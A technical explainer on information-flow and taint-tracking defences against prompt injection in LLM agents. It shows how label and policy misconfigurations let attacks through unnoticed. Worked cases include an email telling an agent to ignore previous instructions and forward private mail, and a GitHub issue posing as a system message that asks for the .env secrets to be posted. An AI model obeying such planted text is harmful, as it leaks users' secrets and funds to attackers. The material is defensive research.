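# Configuration errors in taint-tracking and information-flow defences for LLM agents

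## What do taint-tracking defences do, and what must a developer configure?

Taint tracking and information-flow control restrict what a program may do with data, based on where the data came from and who may see it. Computer scientists developed these techniques for ordinary software from the 1970s onwards. Since about 2024, researchers have been applying them to LLM agents, which are programs in which a large language model (LLM) works through a user's task by calling tools. Tools are functions that, for example, read an inbox, search the web or send a message.

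A taint-tracking defence labels the data that an agent's tools return, carries those labels over to anything the agent derives from the data, and blocks tool calls that its rules forbid for those labels. Ordinary deterministic code does the blocking, so the defence doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, but it does need the labels and rules to be correct. A developer, an administrator or another piece of software supplies them, and any of these can make mistakes.

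### Prompt injection

These defences are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical case. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails is from an attacker and contains instructions to ignore previous instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the agent complies, it uses the user's access rights to send a private email outside the company.

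Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, assume an attacker who has no direct contact with the agent and can only put text somewhere the agent will later look. The user's request and the planted text then reach the model as a single stream. Willison (2025), the programmer who named the attack prompt injection, writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one category of text while safely applying them to another. Training models to resist the attack, or screening inputs with a classifier, lowers its success rate but doesn't guarantee that it will fail. Willison objects that the attacker's job is to find the one attempt in a hundred that gets through.

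### Label, propagate, check

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about prototypes for working agents, describes a defence that labels data, propagates the labels, and checks them before each tool call.

An integrity label marks data as untrusted if an attacker could have written or influenced it, and as trusted otherwise. A confidentiality label marks who may read the data, either as a level, such as public or private, or as a list of readers.

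Propagation needs a rule for combining labels. The rule usually comes from a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a least upper bound, called their join and written ⊔. For integrity, Costa and colleagues use two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U, where ⊑ means "is no more restrictive than". Therefore T ⊔ U = U, so if an agent writes a paragraph from an internal handbook and a stranger's email, the paragraph is untrusted, however little of the email went into it. Trusted is at the bottom of the ordering because labels move up as data accumulates, and each step up rules out some actions.

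Confidentiality can work the same way with two levels, public below secret. Labels that list the permitted readers are more expressive. The join of two lists is their intersection, because only someone allowed to read both inputs should read what the agent produces from them.

In Microsoft's example of this, which involves no attacker, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, so the readers of that email are {Alex, Priya}. Marco, who is curious about the numbers but not yet authorised to see them, has also emailed Alex, and the readers of his email are {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both emails, any reply it drafts carries the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. Marco is not in that set, so the agent may not send him the reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the intersection would have been {Alex,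 Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply unsupervised.

A system that tracks both integrity and confidentiality gives each piece of data a label for each property. When data is combined, the system joins the two kinds of label separately. Trusted, public data is at the bottom of the combined lattice, and untrusted, secret data is at the top.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, state the final check compactly. Take a call to a tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ. Let ℓ be the label of the context in which the model decided on the call, and ℓᵢ the label of argument aᵢ. The policy, which is the rule for that tool, sets a ceiling π_f for the decision and a ceiling πᵢ for each argument. The call may run if and only if

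ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every i.

Two policies cover most tools in practice. The trusted-action policy permits a call only if the model decided on it in a trusted context, and it can also require the call's arguments to be trusted. It does not restrict how confidential the data may be. The permitted-flow policy is for tools that send data, and it permits a call only if every recipient is allowed to read the data being sent, regardless of the data's integrity.

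Kolluri and colleagues require trusted action for tools with serious consequences. For tools that send data, they require either trusted action or recipients who are already entitled to the data. An agent with a trusted context may therefore send confidential data to new readers, on the assumption that the user meant it to. If the context is untrusted, the agent can send data only to people already entitled to it.

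In the Project X example, the defence in its simplest form blocks both the attempt to forward the top message to the attacker and the legitimate summary for the manager. Forwarding the message fails both policies because the context is untrusted, as it contains text from an outsider, and the attacker's address is not among the message's readers. The summary comes from the same untrusted context. It would pass only if the manager were a reader of every email the agent has read, and the manager was not a reader of the attacker's email.

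### FIDES: keeping the context clean

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) to recover some of those lost tasks. FIDES is a planner, the part of an agent that decides after each message whether to query the model, call a tool or finish.

At the start of a run, the context holds the developer's system message and the user's request, which FIDES labels trusted and public by default. The context label is the most restrictive combination of the labels of everything the model has read so far, so it starts at trusted and public, the bottom of the lattice. In a basic planner with taint tracking, the first untrusted tool result raises the context label to untrusted (U), where it stays.

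FIDES keeps the context label from rising by hiding data from the model. When a tool returns a result, the planner compares each field's label with the context label. If the field's label is no more restrictive, the field enters the context as text. Otherwise, the planner stores the field and its label in a variable in its memory, and the model sees only the variable's name. For example, after fetching some emails, the model might see the dates, if someone has labelled dates as trusted, but see an identifier such as #read_emails_0.body in place of each body.

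The model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents. Just before the call, the planner replaces the variable name with the stored content, which keeps its original label. In a call to send_message, the decision to send and the choice of recipient can then be trusted while the message is untrusted, and a policy can set a separate ceiling on the label of each.

Some tasks require reading untrusted data. For these, FIDES uses a quarantined model, an LLM without tools that processes the data so that the planning model never reads it. The arrangement comes from Willison (2023), *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. For example, if a user wants the top three emails summarised and sent to a colleague on Slack, the planning model calls read_emails and gets a variable. It passes that variable to the quarantined model with an instruction to summarise, gets a second variable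 back, and sends that. The decision to send is still trusted because the planning model has not read any text written by an outsider.

The summary, however, is not trusted, because output from the quarantined model takes the join of the labels of its inputs. *SPA* (2026), a newer design for agents that persist across queries, uses the same rule and explains that without it an agent could launder an attacker's text by passing it through the quarantined model. One of the three emails can still contain an instruction to return an empty summary, which the quarantined model may follow. To prevent this, a developer has to require that the message be trusted too, and then the task cannot run without approval.

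Other tasks depend on what the data contains. If the user wants a calendar entry only if an email asks for a meeting, the planner needs the answer before it can choose its next call. It can open the variable, which raises the context label to that of the content, or it can ask the quarantined model for an answer of a restricted type. FIDES adds the type to the label and orders types by how much information a value can carry. A yes-or-no answer ranks below a choice from a fixed list, which ranks below free text. A policy can then let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence a consequential call but block an untrusted string, so an attacker who wrote the email controls one bit of the decision. This amounts to endorsement, which means deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Somebody still has to judge whether one bit is a small enough amount of control for the action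 in question. Costa and colleagues did not use restricted outputs in their own benchmark runs because few of the tasks needed them.

Those runs used AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted prompt injections. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic planner. With policy checks on, no injections succeeded against FIDES or the simpler planners. This count excludes a few cases that the benchmark scores as successes but Costa and colleagues do not, such as calls that the policy had stopped and calendar entries that leaked nothing.

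The zero should be read with care because AgentDojo supplies no labels, so Costa and colleagues assigned their own. For confidentiality, they treated an email's sender and recipients as its only readers, though they concede that a real email may have reached other people. For integrity, they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it. This is a sensible baseline for testing enforcement, but it relies on a complete list of the attacks, which no developer of a real agent has. The experiment therefore measures how well the check works when the labels are right.

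The policies were also manual work. Costa and colleagues list one for each of 27 tools. Twenty-one of the tools, including send_money and delete_email, run only if the decision to call them was made in a trusted context. Five more, including send_email, can run either under that condition or if the recipients are already entitled to the content and the message carries no untrusted link. The tool that adds participants to a calendar event must meet both conditions.

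### CaMeL: a program written before any data arrives

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. Its planning model receives the user's request but never the content of tool results. It writes a whole program from the request in a restricted subset of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and tracks which values derive from which others.

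Willison illustrates this with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The resulting program has three statements, which fetch the last email, use a quarantined model to extract an address from it, and call send_email with that address and a fixed subject and body. Nothing in the email can add another statement, because the program was complete before it fetched the email.

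The email can still change the address. Willison says he learned of this flaw in the 2023 design from the CaMeL paper: an attacker who cannot choose the tool may still choose where a document goes. CaMeL addresses this by attaching capabilities to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes these as records of the sources a value came from and the readers who may see it. Because the address derives from the email, it carries the email's source.

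A CaMeL policy is a Python function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their capabilities, and returns allow or deny. In Willison's example, the policies always allow fetching the last email but allow send_email only if the recipient is trusted. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models agents in a small formal language, includes a worked version of CaMeL whose send_email policy checks whether the subject and body are trusted. Whoever writes the function decides which arguments to protect.

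That choice can undo the advantage of tracking arguments. In the AgentDojo policies for FIDES, the rule on send_money checks the label of the decision but not the labels of the arguments. A payment that the user asked for therefore passes even if the planner took the account number from a variable containing untrusted text. FIDES can enforce a stricter rule, but a developer has to write it and accept that paying a bill from an emailed invoice will then need approval.

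According to Kolluri and colleagues, the main difference between the designs is that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on tool results that arrive during the run, whereas FIDES can open a variable, which taints its context. FIDES can therefore take on tasks whose next step depends on what an email contains. CaMeL cannot, but someone can examine its plan before it runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's dynamic typing and exceptions make such analysis hard.

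In a passage that Willison quotes, Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL suffers from "users needing to codify and specify security policies and maintain them". Willison adds that after two decades of working around application security he has not fully figured out Amazon's cloud permission system, and that asking end users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous".

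### The triage agent, correctly labelled

Microsoft has since added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature for Python. Microsoft's documentation uses one example agent throughout, small enough to trace every label by hand. The agent triages issues, which are the bug reports and requests that people file against a software project on the code-hosting site GitHub. It has four tools, configured as follows.

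| Tool | Label on what it returns | Condition for running |
|---|---|---|
| read_issue | untrusted; public if the repository is public, otherwise private | exempt from the integrity check |
| read_file | trusted, private | none |
| write_file | none declared | context must be trusted |
| post_comment | none declared | context must be no more confidential than public |

The tools that return data need labels. The other two are sinks, tools whose calls have consequences, and they need policies.

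An attacker opens an issue titled as a build failure on macOS. It has a plausible error message and, underneath, a paragraph in the style of a system message. This claims that the user has authorised access to the repository's secrets, and it instructs the agent to read the file .env, where projects commonly keep passwords and keys, and to post the contents as a reply. The developer has configured the framework to show untrusted text to the main model and to ask the user when a call breaks a policy. The run then goes like this:

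1. The agent calls read_issue. The whole issue comes back as untrusted and public, and the context label becomes (untrusted, public).
2. The model reads all of it, attack included.
3. Suppose the model is fooled and calls read_file on .env. No rule forbids that. The content is trusted and private, and the join keeps the more restrictive value from each side, so the context is now (untrusted, private).
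4. The model calls post_comment with the secret in the body. The ceiling for that tool is public and the context is private. The framework holds the call and shows the user a prompt naming the tool and the label that caused the block.
5. Had the attacker asked for a change to a configuration file instead, write_file would have failed on integrity, because the context has been untrusted since the first step.

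The secret reached the model, but the labels prevented it from leaving through a comment. The post_comment tool has a ceiling on confidentiality but no declared limit on integrity, so, going by these annotations, an attacker could still use an issue to get the model to post a misleading public comment. This gap is hard to avoid, because a triage agent that could not reply after reading an issue would be of little use.

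By default, the framework stores the issue text in a variable at step 2 and gives the main model only a reference to it. A quarantined model summarises the text. The text may cause that model to write something that looks like a call to read_file, but the framework stores this output as untrusted text in another variable, and no tool runs.

The example resembles an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants connected to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. In Microsoft's account, an issue in a public repository contains a request for information from a private one, and the agent, acting with the access rights of a user who can see both, posts the information publicly. The policy that stops the attack in that account blocks writes to a public channel when the context is both untrusted and private. The ceiling on post_comment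 in step 4 is stricter because it blocks posting from any private context, trusted or not.

### What a person has to decide

The triage agent's defence worked because several separate choices behind it were right. Kolluri and colleagues write that these policies eliminate prompt injection when data is appropriately labelled and the policies are correctly specified. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes an information-flow system for agents that focuses on what to do after a block. It counts the tool declarations and deployment settings, along with the enforcement code, as part of the trusted computing base, meaning the components that must be correct for a security guarantee to hold. The model is outside that base.

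The developer first labels each data source. The developer of read_issue hard-codes integrity as untrusted, because people outside the project write issues, and has the tool compute confidentiality from whether the repository is public. A label may therefore be a constant or the result of a lookup, which can go out of date. Integrity depends on who could have written the data, not just who normally does. Labels can also take more than two values. Nikolaou and colleagues rank provenance, from most to least trusted, as trusted, user, untrusted, and output of a quarantined model.

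Granularity determines how much data shares a label. FIDES lets a tool attach one label to an entire result or separate labels to its fields. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate an email sender's address and that some system-generated timestamps cannot be tampered with, so those fields could be labelled trusted while the body is not. GitHub's own MCP server returns only one label per result, at the top level.

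Defences differ in how they handle unlabelled data. Agent Framework treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted and public unless the developer changes the setting. Kravchenko and colleagues object to any default position in the lattice. APPA marks unlabelled output as unknown and lets it pass through the system until a check needs the missing label. A registered procedure must then supply the label, within a limit set in advance, or the call fails.

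Sink policies require an inventory of what each tool can do. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool called share_legal_packet that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside party in one call. A check on the context label before the call passes, because the agent has not yet read anything confidential. The policy engine can catch the leak in time only if someone has declared that the tool will bring in confidential data. Policies may also depend on facts outside the agent. Microsoft's sample rule for posting to a Teams channel allows the call if the context is trusted. Otherwise, it fetches the current list of channel members and allows the call if all of them may read the content. If some may not, it asks the user.

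Some tools are exempt because they must run in any context. The list of tools that may run when the context is untrusted includes read_issue, because an agent that could not fetch a second issue after the first would stop almost at once.

Endorsement has a counterpart for confidentiality called declassification, a deliberate step that lets confidential data reach readers its label excludes. Both let a blocked agent continue, and one endorsement can cover several calls. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless but untrusted email containing a to-do list of ten items, each of which requires a consequential call. If the user endorses the email, the agent carries out all ten after one question, whereas approving each call separately takes ten questions. Their agent, Prudentia, supports endorsement but not declassification, because they reason that whether it is right to release private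 information depends too much on the situation for a blanket permission. Kravchenko and colleagues tie permission for an exception to a single call in its exact final form and leave every label unchanged.

Finally, the developer chooses how the system responds when a call breaks a policy. Agent Framework can return an error, ask the user, or propagate labels without blocking anything. Microsoft recommends the last option as a trial run before turning on enforcement. For systems that ask the user, Kim and colleagues list further choices about what the prompt should explain and whether the system should remember an answer, with "allow once" and "allow always" as options. They warn that frequent prompts wear people down until they approve risky actions blindly.

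| Decision | What the person settles | What a wrong choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels | Whether an outsider could have written or influenced the data, and who may read it | Wrongly trusted data can drive tools reserved for trusted contexts. Wrongly untrusted data blocks harmless work. Private data with a public label can leave through a public tool. |
| Granularity | One label for a whole result, or one for each field | A single trusted label can cover an attacker's text in one field. A single untrusted label hides or taints fields that no attacker can touch. |
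| Default label | What happens to data that nobody labelled | With a trusted default, each forgotten label is an opening for injection. With an untrusted default, it is a blocked call. With a public default, a forgotten secret can leave. |
| Sink policies | Which tools need a trusted context, which arguments need protection, and how confidential the context may be | A tool without a rule runs on an attacker's instruction even if every label is right. A rule that is too strict stops the tasks the agent exists to do. |
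| Exemptions | Which tools run whatever the context label | An exempt tool that can also write or send gives an attacker a route around the integrity check. |
| Endorsement and declassification | Who may lift a restriction, on what data, and for how many calls | If the permission is too broad, injected instructions count as trusted for later calls, or a secret reaches excluded readers. If it is too narrow, the user has to approve calls one by one. |
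| Response to a violation | Block, ask the user, or only record | Recording alone protects nothing. Asking too often leads people to approve without reading. Blocking outright makes some legitimate tasks impossible. |

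## What protection is left when a label is wrong?

If the source labels and policies are correct, taint-tracking defences guarantee that untrusted data cannot drive a protected action. The enforcement code can apply the labels and policies without fail, but it cannot check whether they are correct, because the label is its only information about where a piece of data came from. When a label is wrong, the remaining protection depends on whether untrusted data was marked as trusted or the reverse, and on how much of the design works without labels.

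### Where the labels enter the proof

In the formal model of FIDES, Costa and colleagues describe the world outside the agent as a datastore, a collection of variables such as emails and files that tools read and write. A function τ gives each variable x a label τ(x). Suppose the agent calls a tool f, the decision to call it has the label ℓ_f, and the arguments have the labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. The result then gets the label

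ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊔ τ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ τ(xₘ),

where x₁ to xₘ are the variables that f may read. The agent's planning loop works out the labels of the decision and the arguments from earlier steps. The function τ and the list of variables come from whoever set up the agent. If τ marks an outsider's email as trusted, and everything else in the formula is trusted, the result is trusted, and the loop carries that label forward exactly as designed. A tool that reads a file missing from its list causes a similar problem, since the file's label never enters the join. The loop also puts the result's label on every variable that the tool may write, so a wrong label spreads to whatever the agent saves.

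The definition of security depends on the labels too. Costa and colleagues show that their loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. The property compares two datastores that agree on every variable labelled public but may differ on the secret ones. It holds if they still agree on every public variable after the same sequence of tool effects is applied to both, so that someone who sees only those variables cannot learn a secret that the agent copied. If a file of passwords is wrongly labelled public, two datastores that agree on every public variable must also agree on the passwords, and posting the passwords on a web page changes both datastores in the same way. The agent leaks the passwords but still satisfies explicit secrecy, because the property protects only data labelled secret.

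For integrity, Costa and colleagues explicitly assume that only data from untrusted sources can contain prompt injections. They treat the agent's configuration as trusted, and they assume that labels either come attached to the data or follow from its content or context. They also mention that a system might relabel an untrusted document as trusted after an off-the-shelf injection classifier has cleared it. The deterministic check would then depend on a probabilistic one, and they warn against weakening the guarantee too far in this way.

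Other systems draw the boundary in about the same place. APPA puts tool declarations and deployment settings in its trusted computing base. *SPA* assumes that an attacker cannot change the deployer's lattices, the tool policies, or the link between each tool's name and its implementation. In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that limits what an agent may do when another agent hands it part of a task. They write that their guarantee is conditional and that the monitor does not repair an overbroad policy. The guarantee still depends on how data is labelled, which permission template is chosen for the workflow, and how the first permission is issued. Without the monitor, people would have to trust the model to stick to its task. They count the change as progress because people can audit these decisions, which seems right as long as somebody does so.

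### The triage agent with one label changed

Suppose, for example, that the developer of the GitHub triage agent has read_issue return issues as trusted, reasoning that they come from the project's own repository, and changes nothing else. The attacker opens an issue that asks for an edit to a configuration file, and the model tries to make the edit.

| Step | Issue labelled untrusted (correct) | Issue labelled trusted (wrong) |
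|---|---|---|
| The run starts | Context is (trusted, public) | Context is (trusted, public) |
| read_issue returns the attacker's text | The text is (untrusted, public) | The text is (trusted, public) |
| By default, the framework decides where the text goes | Into a variable, which only a quarantined model reads | Into the main model's context |
| The context label, if the main model reads the text | trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted | trusted ⊔ trusted = trusted |
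| The model calls write_file, whose ceiling is trusted | untrusted ⊑ trusted is false, so the framework holds the call | trusted ⊑ trusted is true, so the call runs |
| What the user sees | A prompt that names the tool and the label | Nothing |

The check in the fifth row is the same code in both columns, and it gives the right answer for the label it receives.

Some protection remains. If the attacker asks the agent to post the contents of .env in a comment, the agent reads the file and its context becomes (trusted, private). The ceiling on post_comment is public, so the framework still holds the comment. That rule checks only confidentiality, and the file's confidentiality label is correct. However, write_file has no confidentiality ceiling. If the files it writes end up in a public repository, the attacker can ask the agent to write the secret into one of them. If the issue had been labelled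 correctly, the integrity rule would have stopped that write as a side effect.

The join can also hide the mistake. If the agent had read a correctly labelled web page earlier in the same run, its context would already have been untrusted and write_file would have failed. A wrongly trusted source is dangerous only in runs where everything else the model has read is also trusted. A developer who tests the agent on a task that mixes several sources may see the attack fail and conclude that the labels are correct.

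When the context is otherwise clean, one wrong source label lets an attacker use many tools, whereas a mistake in one tool's policy affects only that tool. Under the AgentDojo policies that Costa and colleagues wrote, an attacker whose text counts as trusted could use 26 of the 27 tools, including send_money, update_password and share_file. The remaining tool, which adds participants to a calendar event, would still check who may read the data. The tools belong to four simulated applications, so no single agent would have all of them.

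The protection that remains when a label is wrong depends on the design. In FIDES, the policy checks and the hiding of data from the planning model both use the same label, so a wrong label disables both. Losing the hiding matters because it prevents many injections. With policy checks switched off, Costa and colleagues counted 21 successful injections against FIDES and 152 against the basic planner.

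CaMeL fixes its program before any tool runs, so an email wrongly labelled as trusted still cannot add a statement to the program. But in Willison's example of a reminder sent to Bob, a policy that requires a trusted recipient would accept an address the attacker chose.

*SPA* also withholds tool results from its planner, so its plan would stay intact. Its worked example shows how a wrong label could affect a later task. On Monday a user asks the agent to fetch an invoice and keep the details, and the invoice contains the attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. SPA stores each result with its label and restores that label on retrieval, which is the right behaviour if the label was right. If the deployer had marked the invoice source as high-integrity, the attacker's account number would still be labelled high-integrity when the agent came to pay on Tuesday.

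### One of the two errors is silent

A source can be wrongly untrusted as well as wrongly trusted, and people find out about the two mistakes in very different ways.

Suppose a developer labels an internal handbook as untrusted, although no outsider can edit it. The first time a user asks the agent to read the handbook and then change a file, the framework blocks the call and shows which label was responsible. The user loses a few minutes, has a reason to complain, and can tell the developer which label to check.

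An inbox wrongly labelled as trusted causes no visible problems in normal use. The agent does everything it should, with fewer interruptions than a correctly configured one. During an attack, the malicious call passes the check, and the log records it as a permitted call from a trusted context, just as it would a legitimate request. The first sign of trouble is likely to be missing money or an altered file. Confidentiality labels have the same asymmetry, since marking a public document private leads to blocked messages, but marking a private one public draws no complaints.

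Users report blocked work, and developers respond by relaxing labels, sometimes correctly. But nobody reports a call that should have been blocked and wasn't. Unless someone looks for wrongly trusted sources, most corrections over time will therefore loosen the configuration, and the errors that remain will tend to be the dangerous ones.

This contrast has exceptions. A FIDES planner receives the policy violation as a tool message and can continue, so the user may notice only a slow or slightly odd answer. A user who approves every prompt may also never report a source that was wrongly labelled untrusted.

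### When trust also waives the reader check

In many published policies, a wrong integrity label also defeats the confidentiality check, even though integrity and confidentiality have separate labels. In the triage agent, the confidentiality check still worked when the integrity label was wrong, at least for comments.

Microsoft's sample rule for Teams messages, written in the policy language Rego, is a clear case. With M for the set of channel members and R for the set of people who may read the content, it allows a message if

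the context is trusted, or M ⊆ R.

In the earlier example, Alex's agent has read Priya's preview of the quarterly sales, which Marco is not allowed to see. In the same run, the agent reads an email from an outsider with instructions to post the figures in a channel that Marco belongs to. If the labels are correct, the context is untrusted, so the policy engine fetches the channel's member list, finds Marco on it, and requires Alex's approval. If the developer has labelled all incoming email as trusted, the policy's first condition, that the context is trusted, is met. The message is then sent even though the list of permitted readers is accurate, because that list no longer affects the decision.

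The rule is written this way so that the agent can share the preview with Marco when Alex himself tells it to, which a strict reader check would prevent. Costa and colleagues use the same structure for five of their tools and relate it to the older idea of robust declassification. The assumption that the user intended the disclosure is only as reliable as the integrity label. A context wrongly labelled as trusted also gets past their rule against untrusted links, because the policy accepts trusted context in place of the confidentiality checks.

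Likewise, if the set R is too large, the condition M ⊆ R can come out true when it should be false, and the message may leave from an untrusted context on an attacker's instruction. When the conditions are joined with "or", either wrong label is therefore enough to let through a call that should fail both. If they are joined with "and", as Costa and colleagues do for calendar participants, both labels have to be wrong. As a rough illustration, suppose each label independently has a 2% chance of being wrong in the permissive direction. The "or" rule then lets such a call through with probability 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, and the "and" rule with probability 0.02², or 0.04%. Under the stricter rule, however, Alex can no longer share the preview simply by asking. A developer could soften this by having the framework ask for confirmation whenever a trusted context is about to send data to someone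 outside R, which adds one prompt for each deliberate disclosure.

### Experiments that change the configuration

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested configuration errors directly by keeping their monitor fixed and varying what a person or a connector would supply. Each agent in their system holds a permission that lists a purpose, the categories of data it may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send to, and how far it may delegate. The test set has 45 attacks, covering every combination of five office workflows (such as summarising a contract or triaging email), three places to plant an injection, and three kinds of attack. In 15 attacks the agent tries to send data to an outside server, in 15 it tries to hand another agent more authority than it has, and in 15 it acts after the user has cancelled the task. Each attack is paired with a legitimate action. They replayed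 the attacks and legitimate actions under eleven configurations.

| Configuration | Attacks that ran (of 45) | Legitimate actions blocked (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest sufficient permission | 0 | 0 |
| Outside server added as a destination | 30 | 0 |
| Outside server added, and data labels missing | 30 | 0 |
| Purpose too wide; wrong data label that the permission does not cover; permission to transmit missing | 0 in each | 45 in each |
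| Extra labels; missing labels; wrong label that the permission does cover; extra operation; extra delegation depth | 0 in each | 0 in each |

The two configurations that let attacks through blocked no legitimate work, so an operator who watched only for complaints would not have noticed the failure. The three that blocked legitimate work blocked all of it, but let no attacks through. These results show the asymmetry described earlier. The 30 attacks that got through were the two kinds that need a new destination, and the monitor still stopped the 15 that relied on a cancelled task.

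Tran-Truong and colleagues conclude that label mistakes do most damage when they coincide with an overbroad destination list. Their results don't quite support this. Adding the outside server let 30 attacks through whether or not the labels were missing, so the destination accounted for all the damage on this test set. The five mistakes that were harmless here may be harmful elsewhere, because each attack follows a template and none of the templates was built to exploit an extra label or an extra operation. The labels also describe the kind of data, such as a private email thread, and not whether an attacker could have written it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about wrongly trusted sources, though it is good evidence about overbroad permissions.

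Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026) varied the number of labels in SafeFlow, a system that monitors a group of cooperating agents and blocks a consequential action if the path leading to it matches a forbidden pattern, such as a credential flowing into an external email. Its seven default labels mark protected sources, consequential actions, and attempts to override instructions. SafeFlow assigns them using a language model, a pattern matcher and information about the tools. The attacks come from four benchmarks with 110 harmful tasks each. Many of these tasks are requests from a user rather than injected text.

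With four labels, 22.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 12.7% with seven, 10.4% with ten and 8.9% with fourteen. The share of harmless tasks that SafeFlow wrongly stopped rose from 5.4% with four labels to 7.4% with fourteen. In another run with seven labels, only three passed from one agent to the next, and 22.8% of attacks succeeded. Losing a label between agents was thus about as harmful as not having the category at all. Going from four labels to seven stopped roughly 40 more attacks out of 440. The improvement from seven to ten was smaller, and 10.4% lies within the 95% interval of 9.9% to 16.2% that Dai and colleagues report for the seven-label result.

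In another test, which comes closer to making labels wrong, they planted text in retrieved documents to mislead the language model that reconstructs what each agent is doing. The most effective version falsely claimed that the action was authorised. The share of risky actions that still carried their original source label fell from 98.3% to 93.8%, and attack success rose from 12.7% to 15.4%. The direction is as expected, but a change of that size could be chance.

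Neither set of experiments included a source that an attacker can write to but that is marked trusted. For a deterministic check, the rules already determine how this error changes what is permitted, as with the triage agent. An experiment would show how often a model follows the attacker's instructions when the check no longer blocks it.

### Why AgentDojo is a poor test of labels

Costa and colleagues used a single set of integrity labels throughout their AgentDojo tests, and they derived those labels from the benchmark's own attacks. Every attack therefore arrived in a field marked untrusted, so their result of zero successful injections could not have revealed a wrongly trusted source.

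A banking task discussed by Costa and colleagues suggests how data wrongly labelled as trusted could influence an agent's decision. The task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Transaction amounts and dates were labelled trusted because no attack in AgentDojo targets them, while the subject line was untrusted and hidden. The agent saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password. Costa and colleagues note that this breaks no policy, since the context stayed trusted. In a real bank, however, the sender of a payment chooses the amount. If the list included incoming payments, an outsider could trigger the password change by sending an unusually large sum, though they would not learn the new password.

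Later evaluations compared agents with and without enforcement but did not test the effect of wrong labels. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, a system in which agents act by writing small Haskell programs and an existing information-flow library enforces the policies. The paper compares ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, where 21 user tasks combined with 5 injections give 105 attacks. The experiments covered four recent models (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5) and three styles of attack, with and without policies. CaMeL's strict and normal modes gave nearly the same results.

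All four models resisted all 105 attacks in every setting, even without policy enforcement. In the same simulated workspace, Costa and colleagues had counted 60 successful injections against a basic planner using GPT-4o. The comparison is inexact because CaMeL without policies still separates planning from reading, and ELBA without policies still reads data through separate model calls. Even so, the benchmark's standard attacks no longer show a difference between protected and unprotected agents, at least with these models in these two systems.

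This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to test a configuration. Suppose a developer mistakenly labels every source as trusted and runs the Slack tasks with Opus 4.7. Every integrity check passes, so the agent behaves much like ELBA without policies, which completed 18 of the 21 tasks and resisted every attack. ELBA with policies also resisted every attack but completed only 10 tasks, so the broken configuration would score better than the correct one.

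Enforcement is still worth keeping even though the models resist injections. Zhou and colleagues point to GPT-Red, an automated attack system from OpenAI that consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. They also ran a harsher test. Whenever ELBA passed text containing a planted instruction to a model, they removed the real task from the prompt and left only the attacker's text. In 735 runs per model (seven repetitions of the 105 attacks), between 16% and 42% of injections succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. AgentDojo scored 29 of the runs with policies as successes for the attacker, but on inspection these had only opened a fixed web address, which revealed nothing.

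A test of this kind suits someone checking a configuration because it measures the enforcement rather than the model's judgement. However, it covers only the places where AgentDojo plants its text. To find a wrongly trusted source, a tester also has to plant instructions in the sources marked trusted and see whether a protected tool runs.

### How likely is at least one such error?

A small error rate adds up quickly over many tools. Suppose an organisation labels 80 tools, and each has a 2% chance, independently of the others, of ending up wrongly trusted. The chance that all 80 avoid the error is 0.98⁸⁰, or about 0.20. The chance of at least one wrongly trusted tool is therefore

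1 − 0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.80.

The expected number of such tools is 80 × 0.02 = 1.6. Halving the error rate to 1% still leaves a 55% chance of at least one. To get that chance below 10%, the organisation would have to make this mistake on no more than about one tool in 760.

The 2% is illustrative, and the accuracy of labelling by people and by models needs separate evidence. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because labelling mistakes tend to share a cause. For example, a developer may believe that everything on the company's servers is safe, or a template may give the same label to every tool from a supplier. Suppose the 80 tools come from eight suppliers with ten tools each, and a single decision sets the label for all of a supplier's tools. If each decision has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error falls to 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. But each error affects ten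 tools, so the expected number of wrongly trusted tools is still 1.6. If one decision covers all 80 tools, there is a 2% chance that all of them are wrongly trusted.

Unequal error rates have the opposite effect. If the tools are independent and the average error rate is 2%, the chance of at least one error is 80% when every tool has the same rate and higher when the rates differ, as they would with a mixture of easy and difficult tools.

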